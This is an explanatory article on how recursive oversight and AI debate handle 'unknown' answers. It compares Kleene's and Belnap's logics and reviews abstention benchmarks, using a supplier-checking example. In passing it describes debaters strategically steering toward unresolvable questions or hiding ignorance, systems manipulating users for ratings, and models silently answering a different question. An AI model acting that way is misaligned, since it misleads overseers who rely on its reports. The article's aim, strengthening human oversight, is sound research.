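# Abstention and "unknown" answers in recursive and debate-style oversight of AI systems

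## What are recursive oversight and debate, and where do "unknown" answers arise?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Recursive oversight and debate are two families of methods within it. A recursive method splits a hard question into smaller ones and combines the replies into an answer to the original. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who is usually weaker than either of them. Both methods eventually reach a small question that none of the participants can answer, and someone must decide how to handle the resulting "unknown".

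Such methods address a problem in training. An AI system learns from a signal about how well it is doing, which people can supply by demonstrating a task or rating attempts at it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pointed out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that neither works for tasks too large for one person to take in, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a big computer network. Waiting ten years to see how a policy turned out is too slow. Rating a convenient stand-in, such as users' reported satisfaction, gives the system an incentive to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

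Splitting the task is a way around this, because a person who cannot judge the whole may still be able to judge a piece. *Task Decomposition*, an online introduction to the idea, gives the example of summarizing a book. One splits the book into chapters, the chapters into pages and the pages into paragraphs, until each summary is short enough to check directly. Splitting only helps if people can work on the pieces separately and then combine the results.

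### Amplification

Christiano and colleagues called their method iterated amplification. A person, H, works with several copies of an AI system, X, on the assumption that the group answers better than X does alone. Leaving out some engineering, one round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a sub-question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question.
3. H reads the sub-answer and asks another sub-question, up to a fixed number of times.
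4. H answers the original question in light of the sub-answers.
5. X trains on the question and H's answer, so that later it can produce such an answer unaided.

(Human time is expensive, so in practice a second model learns to imitate H and takes over most of the asking.)

At the start, X replies at random and H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns too, and the process repeats with harder questions. Each round splits a question only once. But each copy's reply stands in for the answer H would have reached by asking further sub-questions, so we can unfold the process into an answer tree, with the root question at the top, each question's sub-questions below it, and a reply at every node.

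Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in the role of H. X learned almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. They stated explicitly that these experiments do not show whether people can split up messy real-world questions.

### Debate

An overseer who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it once somebody points it out. That is the starting point of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Of course, the claim to have found a flaw may itself have a flaw, so someone should be there to point that out as well. Their game has five parts:

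1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and each trains to win.

All of this rests on a bet that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

Counting prime numbers shows how an argument narrows. Suppose Alice claims that there are a certain number of primes below one billion. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her claim about the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about thirty rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

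Ordinary disputes can narrow similarly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate over a large software change. The reviewer attacks one function, then one step inside it that calls an outside library, until the two sides disagree only about which version of the library the live system runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

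A debate follows one path down the answer tree, whereas amplification draws on all the branches. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each sub-question and has no stake in the root answer. In a debate, the replies come from a party that is trying to win, so a debater with a weak case seems to have an incentive to steer toward a sub-question that nobody can resolve.

How well debate works depends heavily on who judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

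### A supplier with three conditions

Suppose a buyer wants to check the claim "this supplier meets all three conditions". The supplier must hold a licence, be solvent and have no pending lawsuits. The overseer splits the root question accordingly:

- Does the supplier hold a licence? The licensing register confirms that it does.
- Is the supplier solvent? One auditor concluded that it is, and another concluded that it is not.
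- Is the supplier free of pending lawsuits? The court records are unavailable.

The rule for combining the replies is AND, so the root claim is true if all three parts are true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents the most recent theoretical protocol for debate, gives AND as the simplest example of such a rule. In this protocol, every sub-answer and every human judgment is either 0 or 1. The symbol ⊥ means that the rule has rejected the way somebody split the question, not that an answer is unknown. In the supplier example, the licence part therefore gets a 1, but there is no value to record for the other two parts.

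This is a reasonable idealisation, since the supplier either faces a lawsuit today or it doesn't. But nobody involved in the check can find out which.

### Sources of an "unknown"

The evidence on the solvency question conflicts, supporting incompatible answers, whereas evidence on the lawsuit question is missing. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of missing evidence: two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Missing evidence is easy to confuse with evidence of absence. If a search of the complete court register finds no lawsuits, the overseer has good reason to believe there are none, but if the overseer cannot open the register, it has no evidence either way.

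Work on abstention often treats conflicting evidence and missing evidence as the same. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on questions that combine text with images, classes a question as unanswerable when the required information is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or out of scope, and the correct output in every case is the same abstention, with no reason given. That may be enough for scoring one model on one question. In a tree of subquestions, it loses useful information, because a third audit might settle whether the supplier is solvent but would not help with the question about lawsuits.

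The question itself can also be ambiguous. "Solvent" can mean that a company pays its bills as they fall due, or that its assets exceed its debts, and a company can pass one test while failing the other. Both auditors may have been right, in which case more audits would not help until the buyer said which meaning was intended. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that in many failures to abstain, the model answers a different question without saying so. An answerer does this if it cannot open the court records and replies instead that the newspapers mention no lawsuits.

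"Unknown" answers can also arise from the limits of the answerer. Suppose the two audits disagree only because they treat a long lease differently. An experienced accountant could reconcile them in an afternoon, but a small language model could not. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks mostly sort unanswerable questions by what is wrong with the question. Those labels are the same for every model, so they don't explain why a particular model cannot answer. In a debate, both sides can have the same limit. In an obfuscated argument, for example, the debaters know that there is an error, but neither can feasibly locate it.

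Finally, the budget can run out. Amplification allows a fixed number of sub-questions, and a debate has a limited number of turns. If the overseer may ask only two questions about the supplier, the lawsuits never come up, even if the records are in an open archive.

These sources can overlap, and the answerer often cannot tell which one applies. A model that fails to find any court records may not know whether the court sealed them or its own search was poor. An answer tree can therefore contain an honest "unknown" with the wrong reason attached.

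### Who abstains

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, with hedged and self-contradictory replies in the middle. The survey also covers refusals on ethical grounds. Such a refusal gives no information about whether the supplier is solvent, so an overseer who groups it with other "unknown" answers will misread the tree.

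In amplification, a copy of X may decline a sub-question, or the person combining the sub-answers may abstain after finding them inconsistent. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues include an example of the second case. To find the distance from point x to point y in a network, H asks X for the first point along the way, then checks whether that point is next to x. If it isn't, H returns the symbol "?". In this case X has given a definite but wrong answer. The "?" records the failed check, and the network may well contain a valid path.

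Evidence from 2025 suggests that answerers are more likely to abstain too rarely than too often. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions that call for abstention, including ones with false premises or no known answer, and found that training a model for reasoning made its abstention worse, by 24% on average. Newer models may behave differently.

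Debaters are trying to win, so a debater may abstain for strategic reasons, which affects how much its abstention should count. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. Without this condition, "nobody can know" would win every debate. For example, Alice might claim that the supplier's status cannot be established because the court records are unavailable. Bob could beat her by producing the records, or by showing that the licence is a forgery, since one failed condition settles the root question. Irving and colleagues also admit that it is hard to verify whether debaters claim ignorance as often as they should. People would notice if debaters claimed it constantly, but might not notice if debaters failed to admit ignorance when they should and their opponents could not show this.

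All of that assumes that debaters choose their own positions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes experiments that assign each debater an answer to defend, so debaters cannot argue that the answer is unknown. Expressing uncertainty is left to the judges, who gave probabilities so that they could report low confidence after a confusing or undecidable debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a looser arrangement in which a critic may agree or disagree with a proposed answer, though agreeing is very different from admitting that one doesn't know.

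AI judges may not abstain even when they are allowed to, so a decisive verdict from one is weak evidence that the question has a clear answer. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows its methods from wargame refereeing, a panel of AI judges could register "not sure" by reporting confidence below 0.4. None did so in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence reported was 0.56. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) likewise finds that language models acting as judges under-use verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow them. It distinguishes two reasons for such verdicts, one of which is conflicting evidence, and uses a separate controller to decide whether to release a judge's verdict.

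### What to report, how to count it, and what happens at the root

The "?" answer used by Christiano and colleagues raises three problems. One is deciding what to report. H returned "?" whether the sub-answers were inconsistent or merely inconclusive, so the recipient could not tell which was the case.

Another issue is how to count abstentions. Christiano and colleagues left "?" out when they measured accuracy, reasoning that such replies are easy to predict and do not show that the system has mastered the task. That is sensible for their purpose, but it can make a system look far better than it is. If an answerer correctly confirms the supplier's licence and abstains on the other two questions, its selective accuracy, which counts only the answers given, is one out of one, while its overall accuracy is one out of three.

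The remaining problem is how an abstention affects the root answer. The licence is confirmed but the other two conditions are unresolved, so the overseer cannot say either that the supplier meets all three conditions or that it fails one. Passing "unknown" up the tree is honest, but in a deep tree with many such gaps it could leave almost every root question unanswered. Forcing each gap into a yes or a no produces an answer, but the buyer then signs or rejects a contract without being able to tell that the answer depends on a guess.

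## What should a sub-answer report when evidence conflicts or is missing?

What the buyer learns about the supplier depends partly on which replies the overseer allows. The register confirms the licence, two auditors disagree about solvency, and the court records are unavailable. Four possible vocabularies would report this as follows:

| Allowed replies | Licence | Solvent | Free of lawsuits | All three conditions met? |
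|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | yes | a guess | a guess | depends on the guesses |
| Yes, no or unknown | yes | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Separate values for conflict and missing evidence | told true | both | neither | told false |
| Unknown with a reason and the evidence | yes | unknown: the audits conflict (both attached) | unknown: the court records are closed | unknown, with both reasons |

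The "told false" in the third row is odd because nobody has refuted any of the three conditions, but it follows from the rules of a well-known logic from 1977.

"Unknown" describes the checker's knowledge, and the extra values do not imply that the facts themselves are undecided. Fulda, in *A Classicist's Note on Two-, Three-, and Four-Valued Logic*, calls two-valued logic the logic of reality, three-valued logic the logic of knowledge about reality, and four-valued logic the logic of beliefs about reality.

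### Yes or no only

If the overseer accepts only "yes" and "no", the answerer needs a policy for questions the evidence doesn't settle. Answering "no" to anything unproven isn't reliably cautious, because its effect depends on how the question is worded. If the court records are unavailable, the answerer would say "no" to both "Is the supplier free of pending lawsuits?" and "Does the supplier have pending lawsuits?", so the supplier would fail under the first wording and pass under the second.

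For solvency, the answerer has to side with one of the auditors. The buyer then never hears about the other audit.

### One "unknown" value

The logician Stephen Kleene devised a three-valued logic whose third value, "unknown", is for propositions that nobody can decide. *Degrees of Truth, Ill-Known Sets and Contradiction* (Dubois, 2010) explains how to derive its truth tables by replacing each "unknown" with true and then with false. If every substitution gives the same result, the combined proposition takes that value. Otherwise, it is unknown.

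| AND | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | unknown | false |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | false |
| **false** | false | false | false |

| OR | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true |
| **unknown** | true | unknown | unknown |
| **false** | true | unknown | false |

NOT swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. One can also write false as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1. AND then takes the smaller number, OR takes the larger, and NOT subtracts from 1. (The ½ just marks the middle position. It doesn't mean a probability of 50%.)

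For the supplier, AND gives min(1, ½, ½) = ½, so the root answer is unknown. If the licence is forged, the result is min(0, ½, ½) = 0, and the supplier fails whatever the auditors and the court might have added. This is the "strong" version of Kleene's logic. In the weak version, one unknown part makes the whole combination unknown, so an overseer using it would keep investigating the supplier's solvency even after learning that the licence was forged.

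The strong tables still give "unknown" too often. If p is unknown, "p or not p" evaluates to max(½, ½) = ½, also unknown, even though the supplier must be either solvent or insolvent.

When somebody splits a question into cases, combining the sub-answers can give "unknown" even though the evidence settles the question. Suppose the buyer wants to know whether it can recover its deposit. If the supplier is solvent, the supplier will refund it. If the supplier is insolvent, an insurer will. The overseer has confirmed both arrangements, so the deposit is safe. But the tree contains two branches, "solvent, and the supplier refunds" and "insolvent, and the insurer refunds". Each is unknown because solvency is unknown, and unknown OR unknown is unknown.

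Changing the truth table would not help, because a table has only one entry for "unknown OR unknown." When both parts are unknown, "solvent or insolvent" is still certainly true, but "solvent or free of lawsuits" might be false. Telling them apart requires knowing how the two parts are related, which can't be determined from the values alone.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluations avoids the problem. One fills in the missing facts in every possible way, using the same value wherever the same fact appears, and accepts the root claim if it is true every time. The deposit example has two cases, and the buyer gets its money back in both. Dubois describes Kleene's logic as an imprecise approximation to this method. It errs only by answering "unknown" too often. When Kleene's tables give "true" or "false", checking every case gives the same answer.

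But checking every case can take a lot of work, since twenty separate unknowns can produce over a million cases. The overseer also has to notice when two branches depend on the same fact. This is harder in amplification, where separate copies of the model answer separate sub-questions. For example, one copy might reply "unknown" to a question about solvency and another "unknown" to a question about insolvency, and the overseer would have to recognise that both replies reflect the same missing fact.

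### Belnap's four values

Kleene's single "unknown" covers both the conflicting audits and the closed court records. The philosopher Nuel Belnap separated the two cases in *How a computer should think* (1977), which considers a question-answering computer that collects statements from several sources and draws inferences from them. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a computer that accepted both audits could infer that the supplier is based in Peru. Belnap wanted a logic in which a small inconsistency would not have that effect.

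The computer gives each basic statement one of four values:

- **Told true:** at least one source has asserted it and none has denied it.
- **Told false:** at least one source has denied it and none has asserted it.
- **Both:** one source has asserted it and another has denied it.
- **Neither:** no source has said anything about it.

It's easiest to think of each value as a pair of marks, one for "somebody asserted this" and one for "somebody denied this". "Both" has both marks and "neither" has none. An AND gets the "asserted" mark if both parts have it, and the "denied" mark if at least one part has it. For OR it is the other way round, and NOT swaps the marks. The table for AND is then:

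| AND | told true | both | neither | told false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **told true** | told true | both | neither | told false |
| **both** | both | both | **told false** | told false |
| **neither** | neither | **told false** | neither | told false |
| **told false** | told false | told false | told false | told false |

Removing the row and column for either "both" or "neither" from this table leaves Kleene's table, with the other as the unknown. Only the result of combining "both" with "neither" is new.

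In the supplier example, solvency is "both" and freedom from lawsuits is "neither". Their AND lacks the "asserted" mark because nobody has said the supplier is free of lawsuits. It has the "denied" mark because one auditor denied the supplier is solvent. So it is "told false", and adding the confirmed licence makes no difference.

Dubois admits that this looks surprising but says that Belnap had no other choice. This is because Belnap required new information to add marks and never remove them. Suppose the overseer has only the unfavourable audit. Then the combination is "told false" AND "neither", which is "told false". Adding the favourable audit cannot remove the "denied" mark. Now suppose the court records open and reveal a lawsuit. The combination becomes "both" AND "told false", which is "told false", with no "asserted" mark. There cannot have been an "asserted" mark before the records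 opened either, since it would still be there. So when the overseer has both audits and the records are still closed, the combination must be "told false".

The same rules assign "told true" to "the supplier is solvent or free of lawsuits", although nobody has established either part. They also assign it to "the supplier fails at least one condition", so a buyer that blacklists suppliers for failing a condition would blacklist this one.

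### Has the supplier really failed?

Dubois sets out a defence of the result before attacking it. The unfavourable auditor thinks the supplier is insolvent, so would answer no if asked whether the supplier meets all the conditions. The favourable auditor knows nothing about the lawsuits and could not answer. There is therefore one reason to reject the claim and none to accept it. On this reading, "told false" is a fair summary of what the sources would say about the combined claim.

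As Dubois notes, Belnap warned that his four truth values describe what the computer has been told, not what is true. But problems arise because he also meant his truth tables to determine how the computer answers questions about combined statements.

Dubois considers all four possible situations: the supplier is solvent or insolvent, with or without a lawsuit. "Insolvent" is also "both", and "has a lawsuit" is also "neither", so the computer marks each of the four combinations "told false". Joining them with OR also gives "told false", even though one of them must be true.

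A shorter version shows what goes wrong. When asked whether the supplier is free of lawsuits, the computer answers "neither". Asking whether the supplier is either solvent and free of lawsuits or insolvent and free of lawsuits is the same question, but the computer answers "told false". The unfavourable auditor would reject the first case and the favourable auditor would reject the second, but neither would reject both. Belnap's marks record that someone denied each case but not who, so the OR treats the two auditors' separate denials as a denial of the whole.

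The defence therefore works for a single AND but fails once the overseer combines the results, which recursive oversight constantly requires. The four values are still useful for recording what the sources said about one basic question, but the tables are a bad way to reach a verdict.

*On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values*, an earlier version of this critique, attributes the difficulty to confusing truth-values with states of information. Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied in *Generalized truth values*. Another response, which Dubois credits to Arnon Avron and colleagues, lets sources make statements about combined claims as well as basic ones, and makes the rules for merging those statements explicit. Belnap's logic is then one of several possible results, depending on the rules chosen.

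The buyer also needs a rule for which values are good enough to act on. TPTP's reference page *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic* lists "told true" and "both" as the accepted values. A buyer who followed that rule would accept both that the supplier is solvent and that it is insolvent. Andreas Pietz and Umberto Rivieccio proposed keeping the tables but accepting only "told true". When an interviewer asked Belnap about this variant in *The Value of the One Value*, he replied that he had never thought about the matter in that way. The stricter rule is clearly better for the buyer, but it doesn't fix the tables, which would still give "told true" for "solvent or free of lawsuits".

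### More values, or a reason

One could try to fix this by adding values. Suppose two copies of a model look into the supplier's solvency. One finds only the favourable audit and reports "told true", while the other finds both audits and reports "both". Merging these reports into "both" would lose the fact that one copy never saw the second audit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* discusses a computer that similarly collects four-valued reports from other computers. To avoid losing information, it needs a separate value for each possible set of reports, which makes 16.

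By the same reasoning, a computer that collects reports from several of those would need 65,536 truth values. Writing truth tables for a tree five levels deep would be impractical.

*How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) adds a fifth value to Belnap's four, for what cannot be known, and builds two logics with it. An overseer could use this value to avoid pointless searches, such as a search for court records that have been burned. But "cannot be known" is a much stronger claim than "neither", and a model that has only failed to find the records can rarely justify it.

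The alternative is to keep the verdict simple and attach the rest. For the supplier, the two unresolved sub-answers might look like this:

- **Solvency:** unknown, because of a conflict. One auditor concluded that the supplier is solvent and another that it is not. Both reports are attached, with the passages that disagree.
- **Lawsuits:** unknown, because of missing evidence. The court's register is closed. The answerer searched no other source.

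The overseer combines the verdicts with Kleene's tables and reports the reasons for any unknowns that still affect the result. Here the root answer is "unknown", with two reasons. If the licence were a forgery, the root answer would be "no" and the overseer could leave out both reasons. Because the evidence includes its sources, the overseer can also see that two branches depend on the same disputed audit and check the cases together, as in the deposit example.

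A sub-answer may also be "unknown" because of ambiguity, the answerer's own limits or an exhausted budget. It could also report a probability, but 50% alone would still not distinguish two opposing audits from no audits.

The reasons attached to a sub-answer have to be shortened on the way up the tree, because passing every document to the top defeats the purpose of splitting the question. But a careless summary turns the reasons back into a plain "unknown". It seems sensible to pass up a short label for the reason and a pointer to the documents instead of the documents themselves.

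The label can also be wrong, but a reader can check it by reading the two audits to see whether they disagree, or by trying to open the register. To check a bare "unknown", the reader would have to investigate the whole question.

### Models notice some gaps more easily than others

A vocabulary is only useful if the answerer notices which case it is in. *Knowing When Not to Answer* provides some evidence on this from a benchmark of 2,079 questions, drawn from illustrated exam questions and long documents. A little under half are unanswerable because the researchers altered the evidence or the wording, using 22 kinds of alteration in eight classes.

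The results by class come from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had instructions to reason step by step and a strong warning about the consequences of wrong answers. For the questions about documents, they were:

| Alteration | Unanswerable questions | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence removed, such as a hidden page | 354 | 86.4% |
| Evidence corrupted, such as altered figures | 196 | 71.4% |
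| Answer put out of reach, such as by asking about a year the document doesn't cover | 54 | 64.8% |
| Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

The model usually detected that a page was missing but usually failed to abstain when two pieces of evidence disagreed. With 85 questions, the last figure is uncertain by several percentage points, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap.

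Missing evidence is not always easy to notice. The model abstained on only 26.2% of the exam questions whose picture the researchers had cropped or masked, compared with 78.5% of those they had rewritten to ask for something the picture could not show. *Knowing When Not to Answer* proposes that models abstain when the form of the input makes the problem obvious, but try to work out an answer when most of the picture is still there or the document looks complete.

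To create the contradictions, the researchers added a false note and left the original evidence intact, so a model that answered from the document rather than the note was arguably responding sensibly. Human reviewers upheld 98% of the unanswerable items they checked, but that sample covered all the classes, not just contradictions. Scoring also relied on phrases that signal abstention, so it may have counted a good reply as an answer if the model pointed out the contradiction without using one of those phrases.

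Instructions made a large difference too. Without the warning or the step-by-step reasoning, the same model abstained on 17.0% of the unanswerable document questions. Adding the warning raised this to 71.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 67.3% to 64.6%. In another test, one copy of a model answered and another checked the answer, for up to three rounds. If they still disagreed, the system abstained. An overseer who received that abstention could not tell whether the cause was a hidden page, a contradictory note, or a disagreement between the two copies.

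### "Nothing found" and "refused"

*Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes LatWeave, a system that records different types of abstention. LatWeave uses a language model to extract facts from documents, and stores each fact with the text that supports it. It also uses a language model to translate each question into a list of requirements. An ordinary program then looks for entries that meet all the requirements, and no language model writes the answer. If the requirements conflict, or no entry meets them all, the system abstains.

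In Ren and colleagues' example, a search for aquatic mammals returns a whale, and a search for terrestrial whales produces an abstention. They describe the second case as a conflict, but the conflict is between the requirements in the question, not between sources. Disagreement between sources is what matters to the buyer. The published design does not compare the sources of two stored facts, so a search for solvent suppliers might well return this supplier because of the favourable audit.

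The whale example also shows the system abstaining where "no" would be more informative. An overseer using Kleene's tables would want to know that a condition had failed.

Ren and colleagues tested abstention on 130 questions from a dataset whose question writers could not see all the relevant documents. As a result, 35 of the questions had no answer in the material. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | Unanswerable (35) | Answerable (95) |
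|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | 21 | 71 |
| "Sentinel" refusal | 13 | 22 |
| Answered | 1 | 2 (one correct) |

Ren and colleagues don't define a "sentinel" refusal, but it seems to be a deliberate one. They list these refusals among the cases where the initial lookup matched something, and they don't count conflicts separately.

LatWeave reportedly abstained on 34 of the 35 unanswerable questions (97.1%), but it also abstained on 127 of the 130 questions overall. A system that never answered would have scored 100% on the unanswerable ones. On a larger set used for tuning, LatWeave wrongly answered only 5 of 312 unanswerable questions, but it was again reluctant to answer questions in general.

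The labels are also of little use in answering a parent question. An answer existed for 71 of the 92 questions where the system found nothing, and for 22 of the 35 it refused. The sample is too small to read much into the difference between those proportions.

Ren and colleagues then examined the 71 answerable questions where the system had found nothing. In 39 cases, the correct answer was in the store but the search had missed it, so a better search would help. In the other 32, the system had never extracted the answer from the documents, so only rereading them would help. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they already knew the correct answers.

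A "nothing found" result is stronger evidence that no answer exists when the source searched is complete. On 39,093 questions about a ready-made database that contained all the relevant facts, LatWeave's results included a correct answer 99.75% of the time and were empty for only 69 questions. An answerer that reports "nothing found" should also say what it searched and how complete that source was, so that the overseer can judge how much weight to give the report.

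### What a parent question loses

If the sub-answer is "unknown" for both the conflicting audits and the closed court records, whoever answers the parent question won't learn that an auditor has signed a report stating that the supplier is insolvent. A cautious buyer might back out because of that report, but would have no similar reason to do so because the court records are closed.

A conflict can also cast doubt on other sub-answers in the tree. If the two auditors gave conflicting answers to the same question about the same accounts, at least one of them is wrong. If the favourable auditor also supplied the figures behind three other sub-answers, each a confident "yes", the overseer has a reason to recheck those. The closed court register leaves evidence missing but gives no reason to recheck other sub-answers.

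If a sub-answer uses "unknown" for both missing and conflicting evidence, the parent also can't tell how much evidence has been gathered. The supplier's solvency is "unknown" before any audit, "yes" after the favourable audit, and "unknown" again after the unfavourable one. An overseer who keeps asking only until the answer is no longer "unknown" would stop after the first audit and never commission the second. With separate values, the answer goes from "neither" to "told true" to "both", and the overseer can see that "both" reflects more evidence than "neither".

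## How can a system tell that it should abstain?

An answer tree can contain an honest "unknown" only if something prompts the answerer to give one. When a court register is closed, the failed search does this. But language models often answer from memory, where nothing visibly fails, and an invented date looks the same as a remembered one. The overseer then needs some other sign that the answer may be wrong. There are four main kinds:

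| Signal | How to get it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Confident mistakes |
| Agreement between repeated samples | Ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Agreement between ways of asking | Reframe or split the question and compare the answers | A mistake that survives every version of the question |
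| Internal probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity as it answers | Gaps unlike those in the classifier's training data |

An error that every sample shares is especially hard to catch. If a model learned from an outdated article that the supplier is solvent, seven requests may produce seven identical wrong answers, which look the same as seven correct ones. Asking more copies of X in amplification would not help, because they share the same memory. The overseer would need a source outside the model, such as a recent audit.

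Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested how much repeated sampling misses. They drew seven answers to each question and abstained unless at least four agreed. When this rule abstained, the model's usual answer was almost always wrong, but the rule rarely abstained. On a dataset called Bamboogle, it caught only 2% of the errors made by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. (Requiring six matching answers instead of four would have caught more errors, but would also have rejected more correct answers.)

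### Asking the same question in two ways

The main experiment by Madhwal and colleagues compares a model's answer to a whole question with the answer it reaches through sub-questions. One of their questions asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The sub-questions ask for the founding members, then their capitals, then which capital is furthest north. The model has no documents to consult and answers in three ways:

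- **Direct:** it answers the whole question at once.
- **Assistive:** it sees all the sub-questions together and answers them in one reply.
- **Incremental:** it answers each sub-question in a separate request, with the earlier answers filled in. It never sees the original question.

The incremental version is close to amplification, except that the sub-questions are fixed in advance. The researchers checked every split by hand, so a model that answers all the sub-questions correctly must also get the root question right.

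The study tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets of multi-hop questions, which take several steps to answer. Six of the models were open, with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. The other three were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study treats as frontier models.

Splitting the question often raised the open models' accuracy, by as much as 29 percentage points. It raised the frontier models' accuracy in only 10 of 36 comparisons, by at most 5 points, and lowered it in others by up to 8. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that frontier models work through the steps without help. The size of the open models' gain is a little uncertain, because the assistive prompt included worked examples and the direct prompt did not.

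Even when splitting didn't improve the answers, it helped identify the wrong ones. On MuSiQue, one of the harder datasets, the published figures imply that GPT-5.1's direct answer was correct about 70% of the time when the assistive answer agreed with it and about 24% when it didn't.

In disagreement-based abstention, the system replies "I don't know" if the direct and decomposed answers differ in meaning, and otherwise gives the direct answer. Madhwal and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler methods. The first is to ask the model "Are you sure?" after it answers. The second is to show the model 15 worked examples, four of which end in "I don't know", and invite it to abstain when unsure.

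They scored each method on how well it detected wrong direct answers. Precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that the method rejected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. AUROC measures how well a method separates wrong answers from right ones. For a rule that simply accepts or rejects, it is the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of right answers kept, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The results for GPT-5.1, with F1 first and AUROC second, were:

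| Dataset | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" examples | Direct vs assistive | Direct vs incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
| CRAG | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.65 |
| FRAMES | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
| Mintaka | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
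| MuSiQue | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.68 |

Disagreement did even better with Llama 3.3 70B. On Bamboogle, it caught 90% of that model's errors, compared with 37% for "Are you sure?", and reached an F1 of 0.92 and an AUROC of 0.91. Across the three models in the main results, Madhwal and colleagues report that disagreement beat "Are you sure?" on F1 in 16 of 18 pairings of model and dataset.

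High F1 scores are less impressive for weak models. Qwen3 8B scored 0.93 on FRAMES with the assistive version, but 88% of its direct answers there were wrong, so a system that always abstained would have scored 0.94. Qwen3 8B's AUROC of 0.74 is better evidence that disagreement was informative.

On CRAG, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, so the published figures imply that disagreement with the assistive answer caught only about four in ten of its mistakes. Combining that check with "Are you sure?", and abstaining if either raised a doubt, increased F1 to 0.75 and AUROC to 0.81, so the two methods caught partly different errors.

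Disagreement is a reason to abstain, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Madhwal and colleagues manually analyzed 100 examples and attributed about 67% of failures to gaps in knowledge, where both answers were wrong, so switching to the decomposed answer would often replace one error with another.

A recursive system already produces a decomposed answer, so this check requires only one extra direct answer. But the check depends on how well the system splits the question. If the system left out a sub-question about lawsuits, the two answers about the supplier could differ even though every sub-answer was correct.

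A system can also vary the question by changing its framing. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" Models tend to answer Quasimodo, but a historical framing can lead them to name real people instead. The paper's system finds several relevant framings and compares the answers. It reports a conflict if the answers diverge, and insufficient knowledge if they converge on something like "I don't know".

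This could supply the reasons that an answer tree needs, although the conflict is within the model's memory rather than between two auditors. Among the claims in a fact-checking dataset on which the system rightly abstained, it mislabelled 14.3% of the conflicts as insufficient knowledge and 18.7% of the cases of insufficient evidence as conflicts. More seriously, it often didn't abstain when it should have. With GPT-4.1, it handled only 38.5% of the dataset's unanswerable claims correctly.

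### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

On AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues, training models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer made them worse at abstaining. The results suggest that noticing missing information is only part of the problem, because models often gave a definite final answer even when their reasoning expressed uncertainty. Allowing more reasoning generally made them abstain less often, although it improved their accuracy on questions that had answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

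Performance also varied a lot between the benchmark's 20 datasets. Models recognised almost every question in a set of well-known unknowns as unanswerable, but almost never abstained on a set of medical questions that lacked necessary details. A model that abstains on famous unsolved questions may therefore still fail to notice when an overseer has left out information it needs, such as a supplier's accounts.

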